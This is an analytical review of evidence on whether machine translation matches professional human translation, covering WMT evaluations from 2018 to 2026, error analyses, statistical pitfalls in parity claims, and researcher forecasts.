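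For single sentences, raters preferred the first human translation to the second, the second to the machine translation, and the machine translation slightly to the first. The last preference was not significant and came from only two raters, so this circular ranking may be due to chance. Läubli and colleagues write that raters had no significant preference between the second human translation and the machine translation on adequacy. This is true for documents, but the sentence percentages imply a split of about 194 judgments to 144, which would be significant in a sign test.

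On fluency, raters chose the second translation more often than the first for whole documents, by 44% to 34%, and the first slightly more often for single sentences. Neither difference was significant.

"Human level" therefore covers a wide range. A machine can reach it by matching a weak professional and still fall well short of a strong one. In WMT's 2022 English-to-German evaluation, two human translations of the same texts ranked first and third of 16, according to the *REBEAL* paper by Kim and colleagues. The machine that ranked second beat one professional translation and lost to the other, so whether it had reached human level depended on which translation it was compared with.

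A study with a single human translation has a sample of one translator, or at best one agency. More texts and raters will describe that translation more precisely, but they provide no information about other translators. In the variance formula for texts and raters, this adds another term,

σ²(translator) / T

where T is the number of translators, each doing an equal share of the texts. Suppose translators' work varies with a standard deviation of 15 points of net preference. Even a study whose standard error would otherwise be 5.7 points then has one of about 16 points if it wants to generalise to translators as a group. With four translators, each doing a quarter of the texts, this falls to about 9 points, and the researchers don't have to pay for any extra translation.

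### Time, editing and errors

Microsoft's team counted errors only in the machine's output, so Läubli and colleagues had a bilingual co-author classify the errors in 150 sentences from each of the three translations without knowing which was which.

| Sentences containing | First human | Second human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |
| An incorrect word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
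| A missing word that affects meaning | 22 | 62 | 34 |
| A mistranslated name | 16 | 19 | 30 |

More than half of the sentences in the better human translation contained at least one error. The second human translation had about as many sentences with incorrect words as the first, but it had nearly three times as many with missing content and left out more than the machine translation did.

Läubli and colleagues attribute the omissions to the second agency, which edited the translation heavily for fluency. This is plausible, but they had no unedited draft to check, so the original translator could have made the omissions. They recommend that researchers avoid human translations heavily edited for fluency.

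That advice makes the human translation harder to beat on adequacy, but also less typical, because agencies normally revise their work for fluency. It might be better to allow the editing and have a second translator check the result against the source, so that the text reads well and no content is lost.

Time pressure probably matters too. Läubli and colleagues point out that people have limited time, attention and motivation, and do better when they can check their work or have a reputation to protect. They did not test how much these factors affect quality. A study could test the effect of time by giving some translators twice as long as others. Without such a test, if a machine beats a translator who had a tight deadline, the deadline may explain the result.

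WMT's human translations vary because different sponsors pay for different language pairs, so the work goes to different agencies. If the human translation ranks high for Japanese and low for Russian, the agencies may explain part of the difference. The translators are professionals, but Kocmi and colleagues caution that their work doesn't necessarily get the editing that a sworn translation or a published novel would. In the WMT campaigns that Kim and colleagues examined, raters marked errors in between 19% and 87% of the human segments, depending on the language pair.

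Automatic checks don't reliably identify weak human translations. In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues had two language models score the human translations for 13 language pairs. The Icelandic translation got the second-lowest average score, yet human raters ranked it above every machine translation. The two models' scores for it differed by 15 points.

### Human translations that began as machine output

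Many professional translation jobs now consist of correcting a machine's draft, and traces of the draft can survive the corrections. If an agency does this without saying so, a study meant to compare human and machine translation will instead compare edited machine output with unedited machine output. Any mistake that both machines make and the editor misses will count equally against both sides, so the gap between human and machine translation will look smaller than it is.

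The scores from Microsoft's study show such a trace. The corrected Google translation gained 6.2 points on text originally written in English, about halfway between the gains of the from-scratch human translation and the machine translations.

Researchers can check whether a human translation began as machine output by running the source text through the main public systems and measuring how much the results overlap with the translation. In Microsoft's data, Google's BLEU score was so much higher against the reference made from Google's own output than against the one translated from scratch that this check would easily reveal the link. The check is less useful now because a translator can choose from dozens of language models and ask for several rewordings.

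For its 2026 test, WMT (2026) officially encouraged translators to correct machine output and warned that many language pairs would have no human reference. On a separate page for people who build automatic metrics, WMT (2026) said that any references would be machine output that humans had corrected or that software had selected and reviewed. The test did include some translations made from scratch, however.

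If a system beats a corrected translation of this kind, the editor's changes weren't enough to make someone else's draft better than that system's output. This can help a company decide whether to pay for editing, but it doesn't show how the system compares with a person who translates unaided.

Where WMT had no human translation, Kanojia and colleagues built substitutes by choosing among the outputs of seven models. Their first method picked text in the wrong language for about 150 of 3,277 documents, such as Russian instead of Kazakh, because the automatic metrics gave high scores to fluent text in any language. After they fixed this, human raters scored some substitutes level with the strongest competing systems and others up to 17 points lower. Such texts may help developers test their software, but they cannot show how machine translation compares with human translation.

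### The best human translation money can buy

No published study appears to have commissioned the best possible human translation and compared it with a current system's output. That would mean hiring translators who specialize in the subject, giving them plenty of time, and paying a second translator to check every sentence against the source. Only partial evidence exists on how such a translation would compare.

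In 2018, Microsoft's team ordered a new human translation because they doubted the quality of WMT's. On text first written in Chinese, their system, Combo-6, scored higher than WMT's reference but lower than the new translation. With so few texts, neither difference was statistically significant, but both were large enough to show that the result could depend heavily on how the human translation is commissioned.

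The published novel translations that Ferstler and colleagues used come closer, since publishers normally edit translations. Readers clearly preferred them, but that doesn't show they were more accurate, and the preference may not carry over to contracts or news.

The translations in the Last Translation Benchmark had other advantages, because their writers knew exactly what made each text hard and a reviewer approved the result. Raters who hadn't seen the rules still gave them only 81.4 out of 100. Even an excellent translation will probably not score close to 100 with every rater, so researchers should measure the best human version's score instead of assuming it is perfect.

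Researchers can get a very good human translation by ordering several translations of each document and keeping the best. They would then need one set of raters to choose the translations and another to compare them with the machine's. If they used the same ratings for both, some translations would be chosen because they were rated too highly by chance, and the human translations would look better than they were. Combining several human attempts is fair to the machine, since Combo-6 also combined several models.

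### Average, typical or best?

Suppose five translators' versions of a manual score 70, 80, 84, 86 and 90, and a machine's version scores 83. The machine beats the human average of 82, which sounds like parity, but it scores lower than three of the five translators and 7 points below the best one. An honest report could include any of these results.

The average is the least useful of the three standards, because one bad translator can pull it down and buyers hire individual translators. A buyer wants to know how machine translation compares with the typical paid translation, meaning what an agency would deliver for the same text at the going rate and by the usual deadline. If the agency would deliver corrected machine output, that is the right comparison for this buyer.

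The typical human translation is too low a standard for some purposes. A court or a drug company should compare the machine's output with a translation that a second person has checked, since it ought to be using checked translations already. A system described as "super-human" should have to beat the best translators when they work from scratch and have enough time. If even a few people can do clearly better, the system hasn't reached the limit of human ability.

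A typical paid translation seems the most sensible default for testing the ordinary claim that a machine is "as good as a professional", provided that the study reports the fee, the deadline, the amount of revision and any use of machines. But as more agencies start from a machine's draft, typical human translations will become more like machine output, and parity will become easier to reach even if the machines stop improving. Researchers could check whether this has happened by including a few translators who work from scratch.

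## What comparisons have found, from 2018 to 2026

Much of the evidence on how machine translations compare with human ones comes from WMT's results tables. Raters often score an unlabelled human translation alongside the machine ones. If they judge each candidate against a human reference rather than the source, that reference can't also be a candidate, so the organisers need a second human translation of the same texts.

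The table's row for the human translation is easy to misread, partly because of how WMT forms its ranking clusters and partly because WMT compares that translation with so many systems at once.

### What a shared cluster can hide

WMT has generally separated two clusters only where every candidate in the higher one scored significantly better than every candidate in the lower one. Suppose differences of 3 points or more are significant, and system A scores 86, system B 84 and the human translation 82. System A scores significantly higher than the human translation, but system B doesn't differ significantly from either, so all three share the top cluster. Without system B, the human translation would be in the second cluster with the same score.

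A place in the top cluster therefore doesn't show that the human translation was equivalent to the best machine's. It may have tied with the best machine, led it, or even lost to it significantly. A place in a lower cluster is more informative, because it means every system in the top cluster significantly outscored the human translation.

Small tests also produce large clusters. For WMT's 2025 test, Kocmi and colleagues collected 384 English source segments from 113 documents. A test of that size has little power to detect small differences, so a human translation that is slightly better or worse than a machine translation will usually fall in the same cluster.

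### One human against fifteen machines

The system at the top of a table is usually there partly by luck. If several systems are equally good and their average scores contain random error, the highest score will exceed their true quality by about

c × SE

where SE is the standard error of each average and c depends on the number of systems. It is 1.16 for five systems, 1.74 for fifteen and 1.87 for twenty. With a spread of 29 points between individual scores, as Wei and colleagues found for crowd workers in 2021, and 384 segments, the standard error is about 1.5 points. The best of fifteen systems would then lead an equally good human translation by 2.6 points on average. In practice the advantage is smaller, because a hard text pulls down everyone's score together and few tables have fifteen systems level at the top. With five real contenders, it would be about 1.7 points.

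Significance tests can still favor a lucky system unless they allow for the number of systems compared. If fifteen systems and the human are all equally good, the chance that at least one system significantly outscores the human is about 18%, compared with 2.5% for a single system chosen in advance. WMT's clusters give some protection, because a lucky system can push the human into a lower cluster only if it also significantly outscores everything else below the cluster boundary.

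Researchers can fairly pick the best system on merit, since a buyer can do the same. But a buyer can also choose a good translator, whereas WMT's organisers usually order one translation per language pair and enter whatever the agency delivers. The top system's score may also partly reflect luck. Researchers can remove that luck by using a fresh set of ratings for the final comparison, as they can when picking the best of several human translations. Luck is also unlikely to explain why a system beats the human in many language pairs.

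### English to Czech

In 2018, a system from Charles University in Prague beat the human translation in WMT's English-to-Czech evaluation. Half of the English text had been translated from Czech, and raters scored sentences without context. A year later, the same system lost to the human translation when all the texts were originally written in English and raters could see the surrounding document.

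Easy texts and missing context may partly explain the machine's win in 2018. Missing context can't be the whole explanation, because the human translation also led in 2019 when raters scored segments in isolation.

The system's developers then ran a more careful comparison on the 2018 articles. Popel, Tomkova and colleagues (2020), in *Transforming machine translation*, kept only articles first written in English. Their evaluators, who included professional translators, read the sentences in context without knowing who had translated them. They scored each translation from 0 to 10 for adequacy, fluency and overall quality. The system, which the paper calls CUBBITT, did best on adequacy:

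| Quality | CUBBITT scored higher | Human scored higher | Equal | Net preference for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 52% | 26% | 22% | −26 points |
| Fluency | 26% | 48% | 26% | +22 points |
| Overall | 41% | 38% | 21% | −3 points |

The machine was better at preserving meaning (adequacy) and the human translation read better (fluency), and both differences were statistically significant. The overall difference was not, so the result was a tie. The developers were testing their own system, but the blinding and the system's clear loss on fluency make it hard to dismiss the adequacy result as bias.

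CUBBITT's lead on adequacy therefore survived both changes that WMT made in 2019. This makes the human translation a likely reason for the reversal, since WMT ordered a new one each year. Evaluators who classified the errors for Popel and colleagues found more omissions and additions in the human translation than in CUBBITT's. The articles and raters also changed between 2018 and 2019, so nobody can say how much of the reversal was due to the translator. The adequacy result is good evidence that CUBBITT beat this agency translation, but much weaker evidence that it could beat careful professionals in general.

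Popel and colleagues also tested whether people could tell CUBBITT's translations from human ones. They showed participants source sentences, each with one translation, and asked whether a human or a machine had produced it. Half of the translations were human. Of the 16 participants who saw Google Translate's output, 15 did significantly better than chance, compared with 6 of the 15 who saw CUBBITT's. The nine who didn't do significantly better than chance with CUBBITT included three professional translators.

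The paper reasonably concludes that most participants struggled, but some could tell CUBBITT's output from human work. If all 15 participants had been guessing, fewer than one would have reached significance on average, and six or more would have done so in only about one in 20,000 experiments. The participants who did not reach significance may have seen a smaller difference that their individual tests were too short to detect.

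### The "super-human" results of 2019

In 2019, the WMT organisers reported "super-human" machine translation from English to German, as well as parity between machines and people. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) re-examined these claims for English to German, German to English and English to Russian.

Toral found that raters had seen too little of the text around each sentence, that some had limited translation skill, and that some had judged the output against a reference translation instead of the source. A new evaluation that addressed these problems supported only one of the claims, parity for English to German. In the other two directions, the human translation was better.

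The English-to-German result is another tie. It removes the evidence that the system was better than a human, because a better system should at least win a comparison by competent raters, but it doesn't show that the two were equivalent. The original "super-human" claim also had the selection problem, because it concerned the system that had ranked first.

The same caution applies to Toral's findings in favor of human translation, because they also compare the machine with only one commissioned translation per direction. But they do show that the 2019 claims were fragile, since the same translations were ranked differently once the raters and the presentation changed.

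### Where experts ranked the human translation

For some language pairs, WMT has also had experts mark errors with MQM. *REBEAL*, by Kim and colleagues, collects the results for human references from campaigns between 2022 and 2024. Where a campaign included two human translations, the table gives both ranks.

| Year and language pair | Rank of human reference | Reference segments with an error |
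|---|---|---|
| 2022, English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30.3% |
| 2022, English to Russian | 1st of 16 | 40.5% |
| 2022, English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023, English to German | 1st of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023, Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023, Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | 86.7% |
| 2024, English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 41.9% |
| 2024, English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% |
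| 2024, Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% |

A human reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. Kim and colleagues conclude that the human reference "is no longer the best translation available".

The earlier wins are strong evidence of a human lead in those campaigns. If the human translations had been no better than the machines, one would almost never have come first by luck in five out of six tables with 13 or more candidates. The 2024 results are harder to interpret, because even if every candidate had been equally good, there would have been an almost 80% chance that no human translation came first in any of the three tables. The ranks show that the human translations no longer had a clear lead, but not that any particular machine was better. Showing that would take significance tests on the differences, preferably adjusted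 for picking the best machine after seeing the results.

Another reason for caution is that the language pairs changed. Only English to German appears in all three years, and the best human translation for that pair fell from first to sixth. But the texts, translators and systems were new each time, and the Chinese-to-English reference had already come twelfth in 2023. With three tables per year, a trend could easily be partly due to which agencies WMT's sponsors hired.

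The last column is a poor measure of each human translation's quality. The Spanish reference had the fewest segments with errors but came eighth, while the English-to-Chinese reference had errors in 86% of its segments and came first. Raters, guidelines and texts differ between campaigns, so Kim and colleagues compare only ranks within a campaign. Three people also annotated the English-to-Chinese text, which gave each segment more chances to be marked as having an error.

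Some of the errors were clear mistakes rather than matters of taste. All nine sets contained additions that the source didn't support, and seven contained untranslated fragments of the source. In the three sets where raters labelled mistakes in names separately, these made up 2.6% of the errors for English to Russian, 7.4% for English to Spanish and 14.7% for Hebrew to English. At least 19% of the mistakes in names counted as major in each of the three sets. Many human references therefore contain mistakes that a machine could avoid, so it could rank above them without translating especially well.

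### From seven pairs of eleven to six of fifteen

WMT's main tables for 2024 are more favourable to human translation than the expert ranks, which put the human reference first in none of three language pairs. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the human reference was in the winning cluster for 7 of 11 pairs. The two results don't conflict, because a human translation can come sixth and still share the top cluster.

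Those seven results don't establish parity either, since each could be a tie, a small human lead or one of the bridged clusters described above. In the other four pairs, at least one machine did significantly better than the human reference. Weak references may explain some of this, and the organisers called the English-to-Hindi one "suboptimal". *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* had professional translators mark the English-to-Russian texts again, which showed that the original ratings were also hurried.

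In 2025, when the organisers deliberately chose harder texts, the human reference reached the winning cluster for only 6 of 15 language pairs, down from 7 of 11. The drop may reflect better machine translation, but with so few pairs it could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.43 in an exact test), and WMT had also changed several of the languages.

The nine pairs in which the human translation fell below the top cluster provide stronger evidence, because the winning machines scored significantly higher than the translation WMT had commissioned. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, finished in the top cluster in 14 of the 16 pairs that Kocmi and colleagues list in the human evaluation. Since it missed the top cluster in only two pairs, it must have beaten the human translation in at least seven of the nine.

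Luck in picking the best system can't explain that record. The human side of the comparison is weaker, because each ranking included only one commissioned translation. In most language pairs, raters also scored individual segments, so they could miss that the human translation was more consistent across the text.

In the same year, Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower than the top systems.

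### Human translations in the 2026 test

WMT changed its human evaluation again in 2026. In March, Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would rate every system under a new contrastive protocol, without first using automatic metrics to eliminate some. Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the findings paper in the conference programme, with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". "Dynamic" refers to a sampling method that lets the organisers cover all the systems without rating every one on every text.

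Many language pairs had no human reference, but raters scored some human translations. Kanojia and colleagues had entered the evaluation with substitute references they built from machine output, and they later reanalysed the released ratings. These contain 102,060 rated items and 561,481 marked errors, from 48 systems. Human translations appear in six of the 16 language pairs the team studied: Czech to German, Chinese to Japanese, and English to German, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese.

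Across those 16 pairs, human translation from scratch had the highest average score of all 44 candidates. Machine output corrected by people came eighth, behind six of the participating systems, under one way of averaging the scores and second under another. The human first place is not decisive, because the human translations had scores in only some of the languages and raters saw each system on a different selection of texts. A candidate with easier texts or more lenient raters would rank higher. Kanojia and colleagues treat these overall ranks as purely descriptive.

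The two averages differ because of speech. In the 2026 test, a spoken document is a single segment, while a set of software messages can contain 37. In the ratings of the substitute references, speech made up 20% of the segments but 66% of the documents, so averaging within each document first gives speech far more weight. This helped the human translations, because the from-scratch ones averaged 83.8 per segment outside speech and nearly the same, 83.4, on speech. Machines scored lower on such material. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those that came with video or screenshots.

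Flawed input may explain part of the human advantage. As in 2025, systems received transcripts that contained errors, while WMT (2026) planned for raters to judge translations against the video. A system could therefore translate its transcript perfectly and still lose points. Systems also lost points for ignoring instructions, such as those about formality or terminology, so the scores cover more than translation in the narrow sense.

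Kanojia and colleagues provide a fairer comparison by restricting the scores to texts for which raters had judged both a human translation and their own entry, PseudoRef, which is almost entirely machine translation selected by software. These are the human leads over it in ESA points, with 95% intervals:

| Human translation | Averaged by | All texts | Without speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | segment | 5.7 (4.5 to 7.0) | 3.6 (2.3 to 5.0) |
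| From scratch | document | 11.3 (9.0 to 13.8) | 5.9 (3.2 to 8.6) |
| Corrected machine output | segment | 5.8 (4.4 to 7.2) | 2.2 (0.7 to 3.7) |
| Corrected machine output | document | 12.7 (10.1 to 15.4) | 1.0 (−1.9 to 4.1) |

On all texts, both kinds of human translation were clearly better than PseudoRef, and by almost the same amount. The gap between first and eighth place in the overall ranking may therefore be due more to which texts each kind was rated on than to any difference between translating from scratch and correcting machine output.

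PseudoRef was not among the strongest entries, however. It did badly where the selection software had chosen the output of smaller translation models over that of GPT-5.5 or Gemini. Kanojia and colleagues also compared it with six leading systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, TRIVE, Wayfinder, Lumen and UvA-MT. In the six language pairs with human translations, these systems beat PseudoRef by an average of 2.7 points (Chinese to Japanese) to 9.5 points (English to Japanese). These six leads average 5.7 points, the same as the human lead.

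Relative to PseudoRef, the human translations scored about the same as the average of the leading machines. If scores are averaged by document, the machines' mean lead over PseudoRef is 9.1 points, which would put the human translations roughly 2 to 4 points ahead of the machines. Both estimates are imprecise, because the human translations and the leading systems were compared with PseudoRef on different sets of segments, and because the machines' leads vary so much between languages that a different mix could change the result by several points. This indirect comparison doesn't establish that either is better or that they are equivalent, but it suggests that a large gap in either direction is unlikely for these language pairs as a whole.

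PseudoRef itself also matched a human translation on two kinds of text. On 295 segments of software text, it led the from-scratch version by 0.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 3.0. On 437 segments of news, it led the corrected version by 0.3 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 2.6. The news interval rules out a difference of more than 3 points in either direction, which a shared cluster can't do.

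This is still not a proper equivalence result. Nobody fixed a 3-point margin beforehand, and Kanojia and colleagues picked these two results after looking at several kinds of text. Segments from the same article also tend to resemble each other, so an interval that accounted for this would probably be wider. In addition, the human translations in the news comparison began as machine output.

The automatic judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* ranked corrected machine output far above translations from scratch. In the 2026 human ratings, the corrected versions placed lower than the from-scratch ones in the overall ranking, and their lead over PseudoRef was similar. If the corrected versions were simply more polished, people should have preferred them too, so it is more plausible that the judge is biased against freer translation. A comparison on identical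 texts would be needed to test this.

The marked errors support the same conclusion. Raters marked more errors per segment in the from-scratch translations than in the corrected machine translations (an average of 1.22 against 0.81), but fewer major errors (0.30 against 0.36). PseudoRef had 1.58 errors per segment, of which 0.55 were major. The corrected machine translations would therefore rank higher if all errors counted equally, but the from-scratch translations would rank slightly higher if the ranking depended mostly on major errors.

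## What a result covers: severe errors, languages, kinds of text and forecasts

Suppose a person and a machine each translate 100 safety notices. In 60 of them, the person's version has four clumsy phrases and the machine's has no errors. In the other 40, the person's version has no errors, but the machine's contains a dangerous instruction, such as to clean a saw without unplugging it. Raters who pick the better version of each notice will prefer the machine by 60 to 40. A sign test gives p = 0.057, so the machine is at parity by Microsoft's definition. With 1,000 notices in the same proportions, the raters' preference for the machine would be statistically significant. Yet few people would call the two sets equal, and the person's would be the right set to use.

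A ranking gives every text one vote, however large the difference between its two translations. Error scores can correct for this, but only if they give enough weight to the worst errors:

| Measure | Human | Machine | Better side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices won | 40 | 60 | Machine |
| Error points per notice, dangerous error = 5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | Machine |
| Error points per notice, dangerous error = 25 | 2.4 | 10.0 | Human |
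| Notices with a dangerous error | 0% | 40% | Human |

The second row uses the usual MQM weights, which Freitag and colleagues chose to make rankings reliable, not to reflect how serious an injury would be. The last row is a worst-case measure that counts only the failures that matter most. A study could also report the average score for the worst 5% of each side's texts.

Dangerous errors are rare in good translations, so a study needs many texts to measure how often they occur. If raters find no dangerous errors in n texts, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of texts with one is about 3/n. Finding none in 300 notices is therefore compatible with a dangerous error in 1 of every 100 notices, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 notices with no dangerous errors. Human translators make dangerous errors too, so a fair study counts them in both human and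 machine translations.

Zouhar and colleagues suggest that people still see machine translation as unreliable because a single critical failure can destroy their trust.

### Parity one segment at a time

Graham, Federmann and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Human-Parity in Machine Translation on the Segment Level*, looked for such failures in the translations behind the 2019 WMT results. They drew 540 random segments from each of the three language pairs in which Facebook's system had tied with or beaten the human translation. Bilingual raters scored the adequacy of each translation by source-based direct assessment, without knowing who had made it. One person's score is too noisy to show whether a particular segment is good, so the researchers averaged at least 15 ratings for each translation.

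Most segments scored above 50 for both sides. These are the segments on which only one side fell below 50:

| Language pair | WMT's 2019 result | Only the machine failed | Only the human failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | Tie | 12 | 0 |
| English to German | Machine better | 2 | 3 |
| German to English | Machine better | 7 | 6 |

For Russian, the human and machine translations tied on average, but the machine was less reliable and produced all 12 failures. If both had been equally likely to fail, a split this uneven would occur in only about one in 2,000 studies. In one failure, the machine wrote that migrant children had been "delayed" instead of "detained", and its translation scored 2.1. For the two German pairs, the failures were divided about evenly between human and machine.

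However, the counts depend on the cut-off. The three human failures in English to German scored between 46.5 and 49.5, and the two machine failures scored just under 41. With a cut-off of 45, the human would have had no failures and the machine two, and with a cut-off of 40, neither would have had any.

Some of the low scores are also hard to believe. For a German sentence about Elon Musk's plan for Tesla, the human translator wrote of taking the company "off the stock exchange" and scored 7.3, while the machine wrote "off the stock market" and scored 96.0. Graham and colleagues blame the human's choice of words, but "stock exchange" is a normal translation of the German *Börse* and could hardly justify a gap of 89 points. Something probably went wrong with the ratings. Any study that relies on its worst scores should have an expert check them, because rating mistakes will be concentrated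 among them too.

Graham and colleagues found nothing that clearly set the 12 Russian failures apart from other sentences. If failures are that unpredictable, a company can't pick out the risky sentences to send to a human translator, so it has to check everything or accept that some errors will get through.

### Other languages and other kinds of text

A study's result applies to texts like the ones it sampled. Extending it to another language or kind of text requires a reason to think the gap between human and machine translation would stay the same, and several studies show that the gap changes easily.

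WMT's 2019 campaign included a side test on English business documents translated into Czech. Poibeau recounts that the machine translations of audit reports matched or beat the human reference on syntax and general understandability but were a little worse on terminology. For agreements, the organisers judged even very good systems' output "practically useless", because no system translated document-specific terms consistently. A lease that calls the same person "the tenant" in one clause and "the occupier" in the next may be easy to read and still cause a lawsuit. Current systems read whole documents, so they should make this mistake less often, but a good readability score still wouldn't show that a contract is safe to sign.

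Specialist texts can also produce ties because errors are rare. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) reports a blind comparison in specialist fields. The machine's output had more segments with errors than the professionals' did, but the difference was not significant. In the German-to-English part, the professionals left something out in 1 of 150 segments. Fisher's exact test, which compares two small counts, would have found a significant difference only if the machine had left something out in at least 8 of 150. According to the paper, a study of parity would need a larger sample.

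Results can differ just as much between languages within a single kind of text. In the hospital study by Martos and colleagues, machine-translated discharge instructions were non-inferior in Spanish on two of four qualities, but inferior on all four in Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. Testing only Spanish would not have revealed the worse results in the other three languages.

Poibeau estimated in 2022 that neural systems worked well for 20 to 30 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. That number is surely higher now, but researchers test parity in languages for which they can find texts, translators and money, so the languages tested are not a random sample. Where professional translators are scarce, it is harder both to build a good system and to find out how good it is. Automatic metrics are a poor substitute for translators' judgments for such languages. Kanojia and colleagues found that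 metrics gave high scores to Russian text that should have been Kazakh.

Speech adds another source of error, because a system can misrecognize a word before translating it. In the WMT 2026 ratings, leaving out speech cut the human lead over a machine-built reference by a third to a half for translations made from scratch.

### Fifteen novels

Fiction is a hard test for a machine because readers care about voice and rhythm as well as meaning. Ferstler and colleagues gave the machine fairly good conditions in their comparison. They chose English as the target language because current models are especially strong in it, and they let their AI agents revise their own drafts. The human side was also strong, with professional translations of acclaimed French, Polish and Japanese novels. All came out in 2025 or 2026, which made it less likely that the models had seen them in training.

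After the full reading, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 choices, which was not statistically significant (the 95% interval for the human share runs from 44% to 80%). In short passages, they preferred it in 522 of 772 choices, which was significant even after allowing for repeated judgments by the same readers on the same books. By Microsoft's definition, the machine would be at parity after the full reading but not in short passages, although the readers and novels were the same. The passage results are better evidence, because 30 choices are too few to estimate the preference precisely.

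Readers also rated each version before they compared the two. The odds of a higher rating were about four times as great for the human translation, for smoothness and for being acceptable as a published book. The human lead was smaller, and not significant, for immersion and for wanting to read on. Readers were fairly or very willing to continue after 54% of the machine versions and 66% of the human versions. Most readers had expected the machine translation to be worse or easier to spot.

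The machine's weak passages were a larger problem than its average. Readers highlighted wording they thought poor:

| Poor wording | Human | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words per 1,000 | 42.9 | 100.7 | 2.3 |
| Passages with at least 100 highlighted words per 1,000 | 11.9% | 41.7% | 3.5 |

In a novel by the Polish writer Wiesław Myśliwski, for example, the machine wrote "his legs refuse obedience", while the human translator wrote that his legs "won't do what they're told to". A reader can overlook one such phrase, but a page full of them is a reason to stop reading.

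Readers' preferences varied much more by book than by source language. They preferred the machine's version in 31% to 34% of passages for each of the three languages, but its share for individual books ranged from 4% to 88%. Both readers of *Hooked*, the novel at the top of that range, consistently preferred the machine's version. A publisher therefore can't infer from the overall share of 32% how readers would receive a particular novel, and would need to test the book itself. The study also doesn't show how well the same agents would translate English novels into Polish or Japanese.

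### Is "human parity" the wrong term?

Poibeau argues that the term "human parity" would mislead even if every study were well designed, because translators do more than these studies measure. They adapt their wording to the reader and the occasion, work out a field's terminology, and correct machine drafts. Comparing human and machine translations of a text leaves out much of this work.

His best example is the French edition of *Deep Learning*, a technical textbook. Press reports said a machine had translated it in 12 hours. But people had spent about three months preparing the system, including marking passages it should leave alone and translating some 200 technical terms by hand, and they spent another ten weeks revising its output. The 12 hours covered only part of the job, so they can't fairly be compared with the time a translator usually takes to do all of it.

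He objects even more strongly to "super-human". The word can fairly be used of a Go program, because the rules of Go determine who won, but translation has no such rules and no single correct answer.

The best reply is that a claim of parity can be about the quality of particular texts rather than the whole profession. Hassan and colleagues defined parity for a particular test set and its human translations. Such a claim can be true even if the machine works nothing like a person and could never do the rest of a translator's job. It can also be useful, since a hospital with no Somali translator on duty at night needs to know how good the machine's leaflet is, whether or not the machine could discuss the wording with a doctor. Poibeau accepts that the comparison is legitimate "to a certain extent" and that machines give people access to texts that nobody would otherwise translate.

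Translations can also be compared without a single correct answer. There is no single correct way to write a recipe, but one that gives the wrong oven temperature is worse than one that doesn't. The comparison with Go does show a limit of human judgment, though. A Go program can win with moves that nobody understands, whereas raters can't reward a translation for qualities they can't perceive.

Language models now use knowledge of the world all the time, which weakens Poibeau's argument that machines could not make a text fit the real world because they lacked such knowledge. They still use it imperfectly. For example, the systems that Zouhar and colleagues tested failed to work out that two nurses who share a men's record must be men.

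On balance, the reply shows that a claim of limited scope can be true, but Poibeau is right about the term "human parity". Readers will take it as a claim about translators in general, however carefully a paper defines it. A title such as "non-inferior to agency translation on Spanish discharge instructions" is clumsy, but it would be much harder to misread.

### What AI researchers forecast

Similar problems of wording affect forecasts. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will reach various milestones. Three of these concern translation, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) prints their full wording. The 2016 medians below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gives them as numbers of years after 2016. The 2022 medians come from Alexander's *Through a Glass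 Darkly*.

| Milestone | Human comparator | 2016 median | 2022 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate most types of text in most popular languages | Someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation | 2024 | 2027 |
| Translate speech in a new language, learned from subtitled films | None | 2026 | 2028 |
| Translate a newly discovered language, using one document that exists in both languages | A team of human experts | about 2033 | 2032 |

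Only 35 to 42 people answered each of these questions in 2016. Alexander's table has 2023, 2026 and 2036 for the 2016 survey, perhaps because he combined the answers differently. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues list the six tasks that researchers expected to take more than ten years. None is a translation task, so all three medians were no later than about 2033.

None of the three milestones mentions a professional translator of ordinary texts, the usual comparator in parity studies. Summaries of the 2016 survey made this unclear. The abstract of its journal version, *Viewpoint*, predicts that AI will "outperform humans" at translating languages by 2024, although the question was about translating roughly as well as an untrained bilingual. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues also caption the article's chart of milestones as showing "human expert/professional performance". Someone who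 read only the abstract or the chart could easily have taken 2024 as a forecast of human parity.

The forecast dates deserve little trust. Machine translation improved greatly between 2016 and 2022, yet the median forecast of when it would match an untrained bilingual shifted to a date three years later. Alexander suspects that respondents partly choose a number of years ahead that sounds reasonable, whatever year it is. In 2022 they predicted that a program would win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although Alexander's judges agreed that one had reached that standard in 2019.

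### Could a ranking study settle them?

The first milestone comes closest to something a ranking study could test. Raters could compare a machine's translations with those of untrained bilinguals, but the study would first need definitions of "most types of text" and "about as good". Without them, people judge the milestone by impression. Alexander marked it as not yet reached. A commenter discussing *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* questioned the same verdict, having counted the milestone as reached after "a few quick tests of ChatGPT". Machines outscore professional translations in many of WMT's language pairs, so they have very probably passed untrained bilinguals in those languages, but this is an inference from comparisons with professional translations.

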